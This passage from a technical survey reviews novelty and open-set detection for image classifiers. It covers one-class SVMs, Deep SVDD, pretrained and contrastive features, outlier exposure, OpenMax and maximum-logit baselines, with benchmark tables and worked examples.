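Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, ran the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the one-class SVM, kernel density estimation (the Parzen window estimate) and a new method based on a neural network, Deep SVDD. For the first two methods, they compressed the pixels to the directions in which the images vary most, keeping at least 95% of the variance. Their results for the individual classes give these averages and ranges:

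| Method | MNIST: mean AUROC (range) | CIFAR-10: mean AUROC (range) |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 91.3% (77.1–99.5%) | 64.8% (50.0–75.9%) |
| Kernel density estimation | 86.9% (73.8–98.9%) | 64.9% (50.1–76.0%) |
| Deep SVDD | 94.8% (88.5–99.7%) | 64.8% (50.8–75.9%) |

The one-class SVM does well on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it is at chance level for birds and reaches only 75.9% for trucks. Kernel density estimation scores within half a point of it on every CIFAR-10 class. This is unsurprising because both methods score an image by adding up Gaussian bumps centred on training images.

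Even the better CIFAR-10 results may have little to do with the objects in the images. Ruff and colleagues note that the classes on which density estimation did best seem to have a strong global structure. Truck images mostly divide into street and sky, and images of deer or frogs have similar colours overall. A detector could therefore score well on frogs by recognising the colours typical of frog images.

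Results for single classes also vary between papers. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, list an average of 62.0% for the one-class SVM on CIFAR-10, close to the 64.8% above. But they list 69.1% for birds instead of 50.0%, and 51.3% for automobiles instead of 63.8%. Differences in preprocessing or kernel width may explain the gaps. Whatever the cause, a pixel-based result for one class is weak evidence of how easy that class is to recognise.

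### A network trained to map images to one point

Deep SVDD is a variant of support vector data description, the method that encloses the mapped training data in the smallest ball. In the original method, the kernel fixes the map and the learner fits the ball. Deep SVDD fixes the centre c of the ball and learns the map, a neural network φ. In its simpler version, training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

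plus a penalty on large network weights, where x₁, …, xₙ are the training images. The novelty score of a new image x is ‖φ(x) − c‖². A second version also fits a radius and uses ν to limit the share of training images outside it, but it did slightly worse in the experiments.

The objective has a trivial solution, in which the network maps every image to c. For example, if the network computes φ(x) = wx + b on single numbers and c = 1, then setting w = 0 and b = 1 maps every input to 1. The training loss is zero, but every dog and every raccoon also gets a novelty score of zero, so the AUROC is 50%. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, because the radius of the ball shrinks to zero.

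Removing the constant b prevents the collapse in this example. If the training inputs are 1 and 2, the best network without b has w = 0.6 and maps them to 0.6 and 1.2. An input of 10 maps to 6 and gets a score of 25.

Ruff and colleagues prove that the same problem affects deep networks and derive three rules for avoiding it. The centre must differ from the output of a network whose weights are all zero, so they set it to the network's average output before training. The network must have no bias terms, which play the role of b. It must also avoid units whose output levels off at a non-zero value, because a unit stuck at that value acts as a bias term.

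These rules prevent specific ways of producing a constant output, but the objective still doesn't penalize the network for mapping raccoons close to c. The network can lower its loss by ignoring any feature that varies among dogs, including features that would distinguish dogs from raccoons. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes preventing collapse as a recurring question for such methods. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) propose another remedy in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*.

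Another way to restrict the network is to prevent it from increasing the distance between any two inputs. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) takes this approach and reports an average of 95.5% on MNIST, about the same as Deep SVDD. Under this restriction, a small change to an image can change its score only slightly, so the method also guarantees a minimum AUROC under attack. That minimum is 78.4% if an attacker can move each image by a distance of 0.14 in pixel space, and 57.5% at twice that distance.

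On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD did better than the one-class SVM on seven classes, though only by a tenth of a point on airplanes, and worse on deer, frogs and trucks. The two methods had the same average over all ten classes, so replacing the kernel with a learned map did not help overall when the only training goal was to bring images of one class together.

### Keeping the detector and changing the features

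Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, separate the two steps. They first train a network on some other task, then discard its final layers and train a one-class SVM on the features it computes. They compare several training tasks:

- Denoising: the network removes noise that the experimenters have added to an image.
- Rotation prediction: the network receives an image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to identify the angle.
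- Contrastive learning: the network gives similar features to two altered copies of one image, for example with different crops and colours, and dissimilar features to different images.

These tasks need no labels, and the networks train only on images of the known class. Sohn and colleagues also used a network with random weights and one trained to classify ImageNet's labelled photographs. The table gives the AUROC of a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel on each set of features. In the last column, faces without glasses are the known class and faces with glasses are the unknown class.

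| Features | CIFAR-10 | Cats and dogs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 61.2% | 50.7% | 57.1% |
| Denoising | 83.4% | 57.3% | 66.8% |
| ImageNet classification | 80.0% | 74.5% | 81.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 90.8% | 83.7% | 65.8% |
| Contrastive learning | 89.0% | 87.7% | 83.5% |
| Contrastive learning with rotated copies | 92.5% | 89.6% | 84.5% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the features changes the result by as much as 31 points, while replacing the one-class SVM with kernel density estimation on the same features changes it by less than one point. This is strong evidence that the poor results on pixels come from the representation rather than the one-class method.

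The detector still matters in some cases. Earlier work judged whether an image was known by the rotation network's confidence that it was upright. This scored 86.8% on CIFAR-10, while kernel density estimation on the same network's features scored 89.3%. On the faces, the scores were 51.4% and 77.4%. A network's confidence in its training task can therefore be a poor measure of novelty even when its features are informative.

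Better features also reduce the need for a curved boundary. On the untrained network's CIFAR-10 features, a one-class SVM scored 50.1% with a linear kernel and 61.2% with a Gaussian kernel. On the best features, it scored 90.7% with the linear kernel and 92.5% with the Gaussian.

Contrastive learning pushes different images apart, so it tends to spread the training images evenly over a sphere, which makes unknown classes harder for a one-class method to detect. If the training images are dogs and they cover the whole sphere, every raccoon lands near some dog, and the method can't separate them by density. The spread becomes more even when the network compares more images at a time, so Sohn and colleagues compare only 32.

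They also add rotated copies of the training images and treat each copy as a different image. The network then has to separate upright dogs from sideways ones, which confines the features of upright dogs to a smaller part of the sphere. This raised the CIFAR-10 result from 89.0% to 92.5%.

Each training task builds in an assumption about which differences matter. Rotation prediction works well for whole objects but poorly for glasses on faces, perhaps because a network can tell which way up a face is without using the glasses. Rotation prediction also relies on photographs having a usual orientation. When Sohn and colleagues rotated the CIFAR-10 training images at random, the result for rotation-prediction features fell to 60.7%, while contrastive learning with rotated copies stayed at 92.4%.

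A test on manufacturing defects shows a similar limit. Kernel density estimation on the contrastive features with rotated copies reached 88.6% for defects in objects such as bottles and cables, but 82.5% for defects in textures such as leather. Sohn and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of defect may require different methods.

### Nearest neighbours on pretrained features

Bergman and colleagues use an even simpler detector. They pass every training image through a network pretrained on ImageNet and store the features. A new image's novelty score is the average squared distance from its features to the *k* nearest stored ones. Setting *k* = 2 usually worked best, though the choice made little difference. The method scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10 without training anything on that dataset. *PANDA* (2020) takes a related approach but adapts the pretrained features to the task.

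Sohn and colleagues got only 80.0% from ImageNet features, and input size is a more likely cause of the difference than the choice of detector. Sohn and colleagues gave the network images of 32 × 32 pixels, while Bergman and colleagues enlarged them to 224 × 224, a typical size for networks trained on ImageNet. They also used a deeper network, which improved their results somewhat. The choice of detector explains little of the difference, because when Bergman and colleagues replaced each known class's stored CIFAR-10 features with their average, the result fell only to 91.9%.

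The two papers therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether ImageNet features are better than features learned from the known class alone. In their main comparisons, their best results on CIFAR-10 are equal. Sohn and colleagues raised theirs to 93.7% by also adding mirrored copies of the training images, and to 94.6% by combining 25 networks. The table leaves out these additions:

| Features and detector | Data used to train the features | CIFAR-10 |
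|---|---|---|
| Pixels, one-class SVM | None | 64.8% |
| Deep SVDD | Known class | 64.8% |
| Contrastive with rotated copies, one-class SVM | Known class | 92.5% |
| ImageNet features at 32 × 32, one-class SVM | ImageNet with labels | 80.0% |
| ImageNet features at 224 × 224, nearest neighbours | ImageNet with labels | 92.5% |

The result with a single centre is also relevant when training data is scarce. A learner needs an enormous sample to trace an irregular region in many dimensions, but very few examples to locate the centre of a compact cluster. Bergman and colleagues report accurate detection on CIFAR-10 from as few as ten training images. High dimensionality is less of a problem if the features already gather each class into a small region.

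The advantage shrinks when the known data are more varied. Bergman and colleagues reversed the test, treating nine CIFAR-10 classes together as known, without their labels, and the remaining class as unknown. Their method scored 71.7%. A competing method based on predicting rotations and other transformations fell from 86.0% to 61.7%. Open-set recognition normally involves several known classes, so results from training on one class probably overstate how well these detectors would do there. Labels for the known classes could recover some of the loss, however.

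### Whether pretraining already covered the unknown classes

ImageNet includes labelled pictures of many kinds of dogs, birds, frogs, ships and trucks. When dogs are the known class and frogs are unknown, only the last step of the system, the detector, trains without frogs. The network that supplies its features has already learned from ImageNet to distinguish frogs from dogs.

Sohn and colleagues attribute the strength of ImageNet features on some collections, including the cats and dogs, to this kind of overlap. One of their experiments suggests that exposure to the other classes helps even without labels. They mixed images from those classes into the data for contrastive learning, up to a share of 10%, and then trained the one-class SVM on known images only. The detector improved as the share of images from the other classes increased.

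Bergman and colleagues call the question of whether their method is supervised "purely philosophical", because anyone can download a pretrained network for free. That is a fair point about cost, but the overlap with ImageNet affects how far the results generalise, since users may want to detect kinds of objects that ImageNet does not include.

Features pretrained on ImageNet are also useful for images that differ from those in ImageNet, though the benefit varies. A method using these features scored 92.2% on objects in aerial photographs and 82.9% on microscope images of white blood cells, while a method based on predicting rotations and shifts scored 83.2% and 60.5%. The rotation-and-shift method is at a disadvantage here because such images have no natural upright position. On small greyscale images of clothing, ImageNet features scored 94.4%, only slightly above the 92.8% of a one-class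 SVM.

The contrastive features with rotated copies are the best evidence that a high score does not require training on classes related to the unknown ones, because their network was trained only on the known class. One could test ImageNet features directly by removing all such related classes from ImageNet, retraining the network and measuring how far the score falls.

### What a few example outliers add

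The methods so far use no examples from outside the known class. Random photographs from the internet are an easy source of such examples, and training with them is called outlier exposure. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) tested how many of these images a detector needs. For CIFAR-10, they took outliers from a collection of 80 million small pictures, with all CIFAR images removed. In a second test on 30 ImageNet classes, they took outliers from ImageNet categories outside the standard 1,000.

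They compared two ways of using the outliers. The first is an ordinary two-class network, which separates known images from outliers with a plane in its feature space. The second, the hypersphere classifier, gives an image with features φ(x) a probability of exp(−‖φ(x)‖²) of being known. This probability falls with distance from the origin, from 78% at distance 0.5 to 2% at distance 2, so the accepted region is a ball. Without outliers, the training objective reduces to that of Deep SVDD with its centre at the origin.

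| Method | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation prediction | No | 90.1% | – |
| Transformation prediction | Yes | 95.6% | 85.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier | Yes | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary two-class network | Yes | 96.1% | 97.7% |

With only 64 outliers, the ordinary network did better on the ImageNet classes than the best earlier method, which had used tens of thousands. With 128, it was competitive on CIFAR-10 with the best methods that use none. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) also covers the cases of a single outlier image and no outliers.

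These results suggest that a classifier does not always need a bounded region to reject unknown classes. The ordinary network accepts a half-space of its features, the kind of region that open-set recognition was meant to avoid, yet it did slightly better than the method that accepts a ball. The ball method did better on MNIST and, when outliers were scarcest, on the ImageNet classes. Bounding the region seems to help most when the negatives are not very informative.

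Ruff and colleagues suggest that a natural image is informative because it contains structure at many scales, from overall layout to fine texture. To test this, they blurred the 64 ImageNet outliers to remove fine detail. Performance dropped quickly even with slight blurring, and with enough blurring the hypersphere classifier became the better of the two.

The outliers also serve as a sample of a background distribution. A network trained to distinguish the known class from these outliers estimates how likely an image is under the known class relative to everyday photographs, a much more relevant comparison than random noise. The unknown classes in these tests also consist of everyday photographs, so the sample resembles them even though it contains none of their classes. Everyday photographs may be less useful for detecting a scratched bottle when the known class is intact bottles. Ruff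 and colleagues do not present the approach as a general solution, and they recommend harder tests such as the one on manufacturing defects.

### Choosing ν and the kernel width without unknown examples

A user of the one-class SVM has to set ν and the kernel width c before any unknown class appears, and the training data may not settle the choice. For example, with the earlier training points 0, 1 and 4 and ν = 1/3, the SVM rejects an input at 2.5 when c = 1 (score 0.07, threshold 0.41) but accepts it when c = 9 (score 0.64, threshold 0.58). Both settings accept all three training points. The narrower kernel, c = 1, is better only if the input at 2.5 comes from an unknown class.

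An experimenter who uses examples of the unknown classes to choose the kernel width is no longer testing detection of unknown classes. In the 2018 comparison, Ruff and colleagues chose the one-class SVM's kernel width by its performance on a random tenth of the test images, including the unknown classes. They acknowledge that this gave it "a small supervised advantage". They also ran it with ν = 0.01 and ν = 0.1 and reported the better result. For kernel density estimation, they chose the width only by how well it predicted held-out training images. The one-class SVM still did no better than kernel density estimation on CIFAR-10, so a badly chosen kernel width is unlikely to explain its weakness there.

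Scheirer and colleagues used the default settings for their one-class SVM, so their results are hard to compare with those of a baseline tuned on the test classes.

The threshold is easier to set, because the calibration method of Thomas and colleagues needs only held-out images from the known classes and works in any number of dimensions. With 1,000 held-out dog images, a threshold that rejects the 50 with the lowest scores gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The method does not control how many raccoon images fall inside the region.

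To choose the kernel width, Thomas and colleagues compute the volume of the regions that hold between 91% and 99% of the held-out data, and pick the width that makes these volumes smallest overall. In a two-dimensional simulation, their method did better over a wide range of widths than the standard one-class SVM did at its best width, which they had picked using the true region. They cite a result that minimising the area under the full curve of volume against probability is equivalent to maximising the AUROC against uniformly distributed negatives. The criterion therefore amounts to tuning on artificial unknown inputs, which for images would be random noise. It also can't be used for images because the volumes are too hard to measure.

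Good features make the detector's parameters less important. Sohn and colleagues kept ν at its default and set the kernel width with a formula based on the features' variance, yet reached 92.5% on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour detection has no kernel width, and a detector that uses a single centre has no parameters to set.

Much of the difficulty then lies in training the features. Sohn and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the number of images compared at a time and other settings on 500 known CIFAR-10 images and 500 from other classes. Their CIFAR-10 results therefore depend partly on examples of the unknown classes. They reused these settings for the other collections, so the results on cats and dogs (89.6%) and faces (84.5%) are better estimates of what a user could expect without such examples.

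## Open-set recognition with deep networks, compared with simple confidence scores

A network trained to tell classes apart already computes a score for each one. If unknown inputs tend to get low scores, a threshold on the highest score could reject them without a separate detector. Open-set methods designed for deep networks have to outperform this threshold to justify their extra steps.

### The softmax and its highest probability

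The last layer of a classification network computes one number, or logit, for each known class. The softmax turns the logits ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K of K known classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The softmax's denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. Suppose a network trained on dogs, frogs and birds outputs the logits 6, 2 and 1 for an image of a raccoon. The softmax then gives "dog" a probability of 97.6%. The logits 1, −3 and −4 give exactly the same probabilities, because subtracting 5 from every logit divides the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level.

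Chow's rule rejects an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. The rule is meant for ambiguous inputs, and nothing in the formula ensures that an input from an unknown class, such as a raccoon, will be ambiguous. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained networks on standard image collections and tested them with inputs from other sources. These unfamiliar inputs still tended to get a lower maximum softmax probability than known ones.

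| Known images | Unknown inputs | AUROC | Mean highest probability for the unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | Typeface characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |

The digit network classified random noise as a digit with an average probability of 91%, yet the AUROC for separating noise from real digits was 90%. This is possible because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and most real digits scored even higher than the noise. The softmax probability can therefore be a useful novelty score even when it is badly wrong as a probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes it as a general-purpose baseline that is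 not easy to beat.

All the unknown inputs in the table come from outside the training collection, which makes them easier to detect than inputs from classes in that collection that were withheld from training.

### High confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that many networks have the same defect as a linear classifier. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each.

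Multiplying an image by a growing factor t moves it along a straight line away from the origin. A straight line cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so the image eventually stays in one region. There each logit changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing logit exceeds the others by a margin that increases without limit. Suppose the logits are 2t + 1 for dog and 1.5t + 3 for frog. They are equal at t = 4, but the probability of "dog" is 95% at t = 10 and 99.97% at t = 20. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no region has two classes whose logits change at the same rate in every direction.

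In a network built from Gaussian functions, by contrast, all the functions approach zero far from the data, and Hein and colleagues prove that each of the K classes then gets a probability close to 1/K.

The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values are bounded. To see how far the problem extends to images, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the results to the valid pixel range, and the CIFAR-10 network still assigned more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the clipped images. At a factor of 8, clipping sets about seven-eighths of the values to their maximum, so the images are pale and speckled and look nothing like the training data.

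To address this, they trained networks to give low confidence to noise, including the noise patterns near each sample that raised confidence most. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unknown inputs | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 82.7% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Classrooms | 87.2% | 85.8% |

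Using noise in place of unknown inputs worked well when those inputs were also noise and, less obviously, when they were house numbers. It did not help with photographs of other objects and scenes. High confidence on inputs far from the known classes is therefore a real defect, but fixing it does not solve the problem of detecting unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

### How OpenMax adds an "unknown" score

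Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaces the softmax in a trained network. It checks whether the logits as a whole look typical of the class with the highest logit. For example, a picture of a hammerhead shark should also raise the logits of other sharks and large fish.

The method has two stages. The first uses the training images:

1. For each known class, average the logit vectors of the images that the network classifies correctly.
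2. Measure the distance of each of those vectors from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The experiments used the largest 20.

The second stage adjusts the logits of each new image:

3. Take the α classes with the highest logits. For each, compute the distance d from the image's logit vector to the class average, and from it the Weibull probability F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where the fit supplies the shift τ, the scale λ and the shape κ. F(d) is close to 0 at ordinary distances and close to 1 at extreme ones.
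4. Multiply the logit of the class ranked i-th by 1 − ((α − i)/α)·F(d), so that the highest-ranked classes can lose the most.
5. Add up the amounts removed, and use the total as the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
6. Apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability falls below a threshold.

The printed algorithm uses exp(−…) instead of F(d), the Weibull distribution function specified in the accompanying text. Only F(d) lowers the scores of distant inputs.

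The raccoon's logits are 6 for "dog", 2 for "frog" and 1 for "bird". Suppose that α = 3, that the average logit vector is (10, 2, 1) for dogs and (2, 10, 1) for frogs, and that both classes have τ = 0, λ = 2 and κ = 2. The raccoon is 4 units from the dog average, where F is 98%. "Dog" ranks first, so it loses two-thirds of 98% of its logit, or 3.93. The raccoon is so far from the frog average that F is almost 100%. "Frog" ranks second, so it loses a third of its logit, or 0.67. "Bird" ranks third and loses nothing. The unknown logit is the sum of these losses, about 4.6.

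| | Dog | Frog | Bird | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 6 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Softmax probability | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% | – |
| OpenMax logit | 2.07 | 1.33 | 1 | 4.59 |
| OpenMax probability | 7.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 87.2% |

OpenMax rejects the raccoon. A typical dog with logits 9, 2 and 1 is one unit from the dog average, so OpenMax barely changes its probability of being a dog, from 99.9% to 99.4%.

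### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult applied OpenMax to AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet 2012 competition. Their test set had 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from classes that the organisers had dropped after 2010, and 15,000 "fooling" images. Fooling images are artificial patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network assigns to some class with near certainty.

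OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the network without rejection. Its F-measure was about 0.595, compared with 0.407 for the 1-vs-set machine trained on the same network's logits.

This is moderate evidence in OpenMax's favour. Half the inputs to be rejected were fooling images, which OpenMax detected especially well, so the pooled gain overstates the likely gain on photographs of new classes. The suggested procedure for choosing α, the number of distances and the threshold also uses a sample of unknown images. Bendale and Boult expect the logits to look normal for unknown classes close to a known one, such as another kind of shark, so they keep the threshold on the highest probability as a second test.

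### Bounded in which space?

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* includes a theorem that thresholding OpenMax's unknown probability limits open space risk. The argument is that F rises with distance from the class averages, so the method behaves like a compact abating probability model. These distances are between logit vectors, and limiting risk in logit space is a weaker guarantee than it seems.

Even for logits, the formula can fail when they are negative. Subtracting 106 from each of the raccoon's logits gives −100, −104 and −105. This vector is about 186 units from the dog average, so F is 1. But shrinking a negative logit toward zero raises it, so "dog" moves from −100 to −33.3. "Unknown" receives the negative amounts removed, which total −101.3. OpenMax then assigns the input to "dog" with a probability of almost 100%. The claimed bound therefore needs a further condition, such as non-negative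 logits.

A bounded region of logits can also correspond to an unbounded region of inputs. A ReLU network for CIFAR-10 reduces 3,072 pixel values to ten logits, so within each of its linear regions, many directions in pixel space leave every logit unchanged. If a linear region extends to infinity in one of these directions, the set of inputs that OpenMax accepts can too. Real images have bounded pixel values, so the practical question is which of them produce logits close to a class average, and the theorem does not cover that.

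A method that rejects fooling images may still accept a known image that has been slightly altered to change its label. A fooling image usually raises one logit without reproducing the pattern of related logits that a real photograph produces, so it ends up far from the class average. A photograph of a hammerhead already has a realistic pattern, and if a small change makes the network label it as another shark, the new logits may also be typical of that shark. Bendale and Boult expect OpenMax to miss such cases but to catch changes between very different classes, such as from hammerhead to scuba diver. They left altered photographs out of the experiment because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose.

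### Better classifiers detect unknown classes better

Training a network better is a simpler alternative to repairing its output. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and the AUROC for detecting unknown ones across the usual test datasets. They used the maximum softmax probability and two versions of adversarial reciprocal points learning (ARPL), a specialised method that learns, for each class, a point representing everything outside that class.

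Some of that correlation may exist only because easy collections are easy in both respects. A comparison on ImageNet avoids this problem because every network learned the same 1,000 classes. Across different designs, the correlation was 0.63 when the unknown classes were unlike the known ones and 0.88 when they were similar. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

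Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks are also better calibrated. In a well-calibrated network, answers given 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. But calibration concerns only images from known classes, so it does not explain why images from unknown classes, such as raccoons, should get low probabilities.

They then improved the baseline with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images, and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain. They also replaced the highest probability with the maximum logit. A dog with logits 10, 6 and 5 gets the same softmax probabilities as the raccoon with 6, 2 and 1, but its maximum logit is higher. Unknown images tend to produce shorter feature vectors and therefore smaller logits, and the softmax discards much of this information.

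| Method | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, as earlier papers reported it | 97.8% | 88.6% | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability, better training | 98.6% | 96.0% | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| Maximum logit, better training | 99.3% | 97.1% | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| ARPL with generated unknowns, better training | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 82.5% |
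| OpenHybrid, as reported | 99.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 79.3% |

The first three collections each had six known classes and four unknown ones, while TinyImageNet had 20 known and 180 unknown. Across these and two other tests, better training raised the softmax probability's average by 13.9 points, and switching to the maximum logit added another 1.7. The maximum logit and the improved ARPL had nearly the same average. This is strong evidence that earlier comparisons had credited specialised methods with gains that came largely from better training.

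OpenHybrid, in the last row, is the closest to support estimation, because it fits a density to the network's features and rejects inputs where that density is low. It has the best CIFAR-10 result. When Vaze and colleagues trained it under their own conditions, it scored well below its published results, probably because the original training ran ten times as long and used batches ten times as large.

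### Unknown classes of graded difficulty

The standard tests choose their unknown classes at random. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of benchmarks, includes four such tests and averages its MNIST results over five splits into known and unknown classes. The choice of split matters, since a maximum-logit detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 can have a standard deviation of 3.5 points across five splits, which is larger than most of the gaps between the improved methods above.

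Vaze and colleagues chose unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. For birds, they used a collection of photographs in which people had marked each image for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They described each species by how often each attribute appeared in its images, and the unknown species whose descriptions were closest to that of a known species formed the hard group. For ImageNet, they measured similarity by distance in the tree of categories, where "elephant" is below "mammal" and "mammal" is below "animal". They call the whole set of tests the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

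| Known classes | Maximum logit, easy / hard | ARPL, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 88.3% / 79.3% | 83.5% / 75.5% |
| 50 aircraft types | 90.7% / 82.3% | 87.0% / 77.7% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.7% / 72.8% | 79.3% / 74.0% |

On ImageNet, moving from easy to hard classes lowered both methods' scores by 5 to 6 points. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered scores by only about 0.6 points. The second change would have been the more serious one as measured by openness, which counts classes.

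For birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues started from a network pretrained without labels on photographs of places rather than on ImageNet, because ImageNet contains some of the same classes. This avoids most of the overlap that complicates results on pretrained features.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) grades unknown classes by how many steps separate them from the known classes in a taxonomy. It uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confidently mistake new classes for very similar known ones.

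### Missing familiar features

According to the familiarity hypothesis, a network with a maximum-logit detector rejects unknown classes because the image lacks familiar features, not because the network detects new ones. Each logit is a weighted sum of learned features. If the dog logit depends on a muzzle, floppy ears and a wagging tail, a raccoon activates only some of these and gets a lower score. The raccoon's mask contributes nothing unless a learned feature responds to it.

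The activations fit this account. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from those classes activates about ten features above a level of 1, while an image from the other four classes activates about six. A second test used photographs with marked object outlines and blurred only the object to find which features respond to it. Familiar object features accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit among images of unknown classes. These results are good evidence about the networks tested, but other networks might still learn features that respond to novelty.

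If the hypothesis is right, hiding a known object should cause false alarms. Blurring the known objects in the outlined photographs reduced the AUROC from 67% to 54%, close to chance. A picture of a dog beside a raccoon should make the detector miss the raccoon, because the dog supplies all the familiar features and keeps the maximum logit high.

A network with more varied features should therefore also detect unknown classes better. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as unknown, training on 80 additional labelled classes raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%. The detector did not use the logits of the extra classes, so the gain came from the features the network had learned in order to distinguish them.

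Distance-based methods should do worse than the maximum logit, because they also count features that are irrelevant to the class. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, after rescaling each direction by how much the training data vary along it. With six known and four unknown CIFAR-10 classes, it reached an AUROC of 60%, compared with 88% for the maximum logit. On the hard ImageNet classes, it reached 52%, compared with 73%. The Mahalanobis method accepts a bounded region of feature space, while the maximum logit accepts an unbounded one, so bounding the region gave no advantage in these tests.

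### Larger comparisons

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from both fields on each other's tasks. Methods that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, which suggests that the choice of unknown inputs matters more than what the task is called. Outlier exposure was the best method on standard benchmarks but performed poorly on a larger one. Scores that depend on the size of the feature vector, such as the maximum logit, were more consistent.

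Researchers are still developing class-wise models of the data as an alternative. *GHOST* fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class and uses it to normalise the logits, with no parameters for the user to tune. It also reports that performance varies dramatically between classes. A single AUROC does not show this variation, so a user who cares about dogs could get a much worse detector than the average implies.

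### Whether these scores address the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both logits and feature distances are unsuited to the task in principle. Low logits indicate that a network is uncertain which known label fits, and large feature distances indicate that an input produces unusual features. An input from an unknown class may produce neither signal, because a network trained only to separate cars from trucks, for example, need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

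In one demonstration, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped, and the Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of 53.7%.

Li and colleagues tested how much information the features of larger networks contain by training a linear classifier on them to separate known from unknown images, using labelled examples of both. Real detectors don't have labelled examples of unknown classes, so this "oracle" shows what a detector could do with the same features if it had them. On difficult unknown classes, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect even with the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

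Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they could not identify which features mattered. When Li and colleagues used unknown examples to choose how many principal directions of the features to keep, the Mahalanobis method improved by more than 10 points on average. Directions chosen for one collection of unknown examples made detection worse on others, so a detector trained without unknown examples has no reliable way to choose them.

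Logit-based scores failed in two ways. First, many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network rightly gives no single label high confidence even though the image belongs to a known class. The scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Second, the network labeled some unknown images with high confidence. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of known images, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones on average across 14 networks.

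Combining logits with feature distances helped on some datasets but not on others. Averaging over many plausible networks, a common way to measure uncertainty, became less useful as the training set grew, because with enough data all the plausible networks make the same predictions, even on images from unknown classes.

Modelling the density of known data does not avoid the problem either. In an example from the same paper, known and unknown inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. Using the true density of the known data as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger numbers as more novel gives 92.1%, because the unknown inputs tend to be larger.

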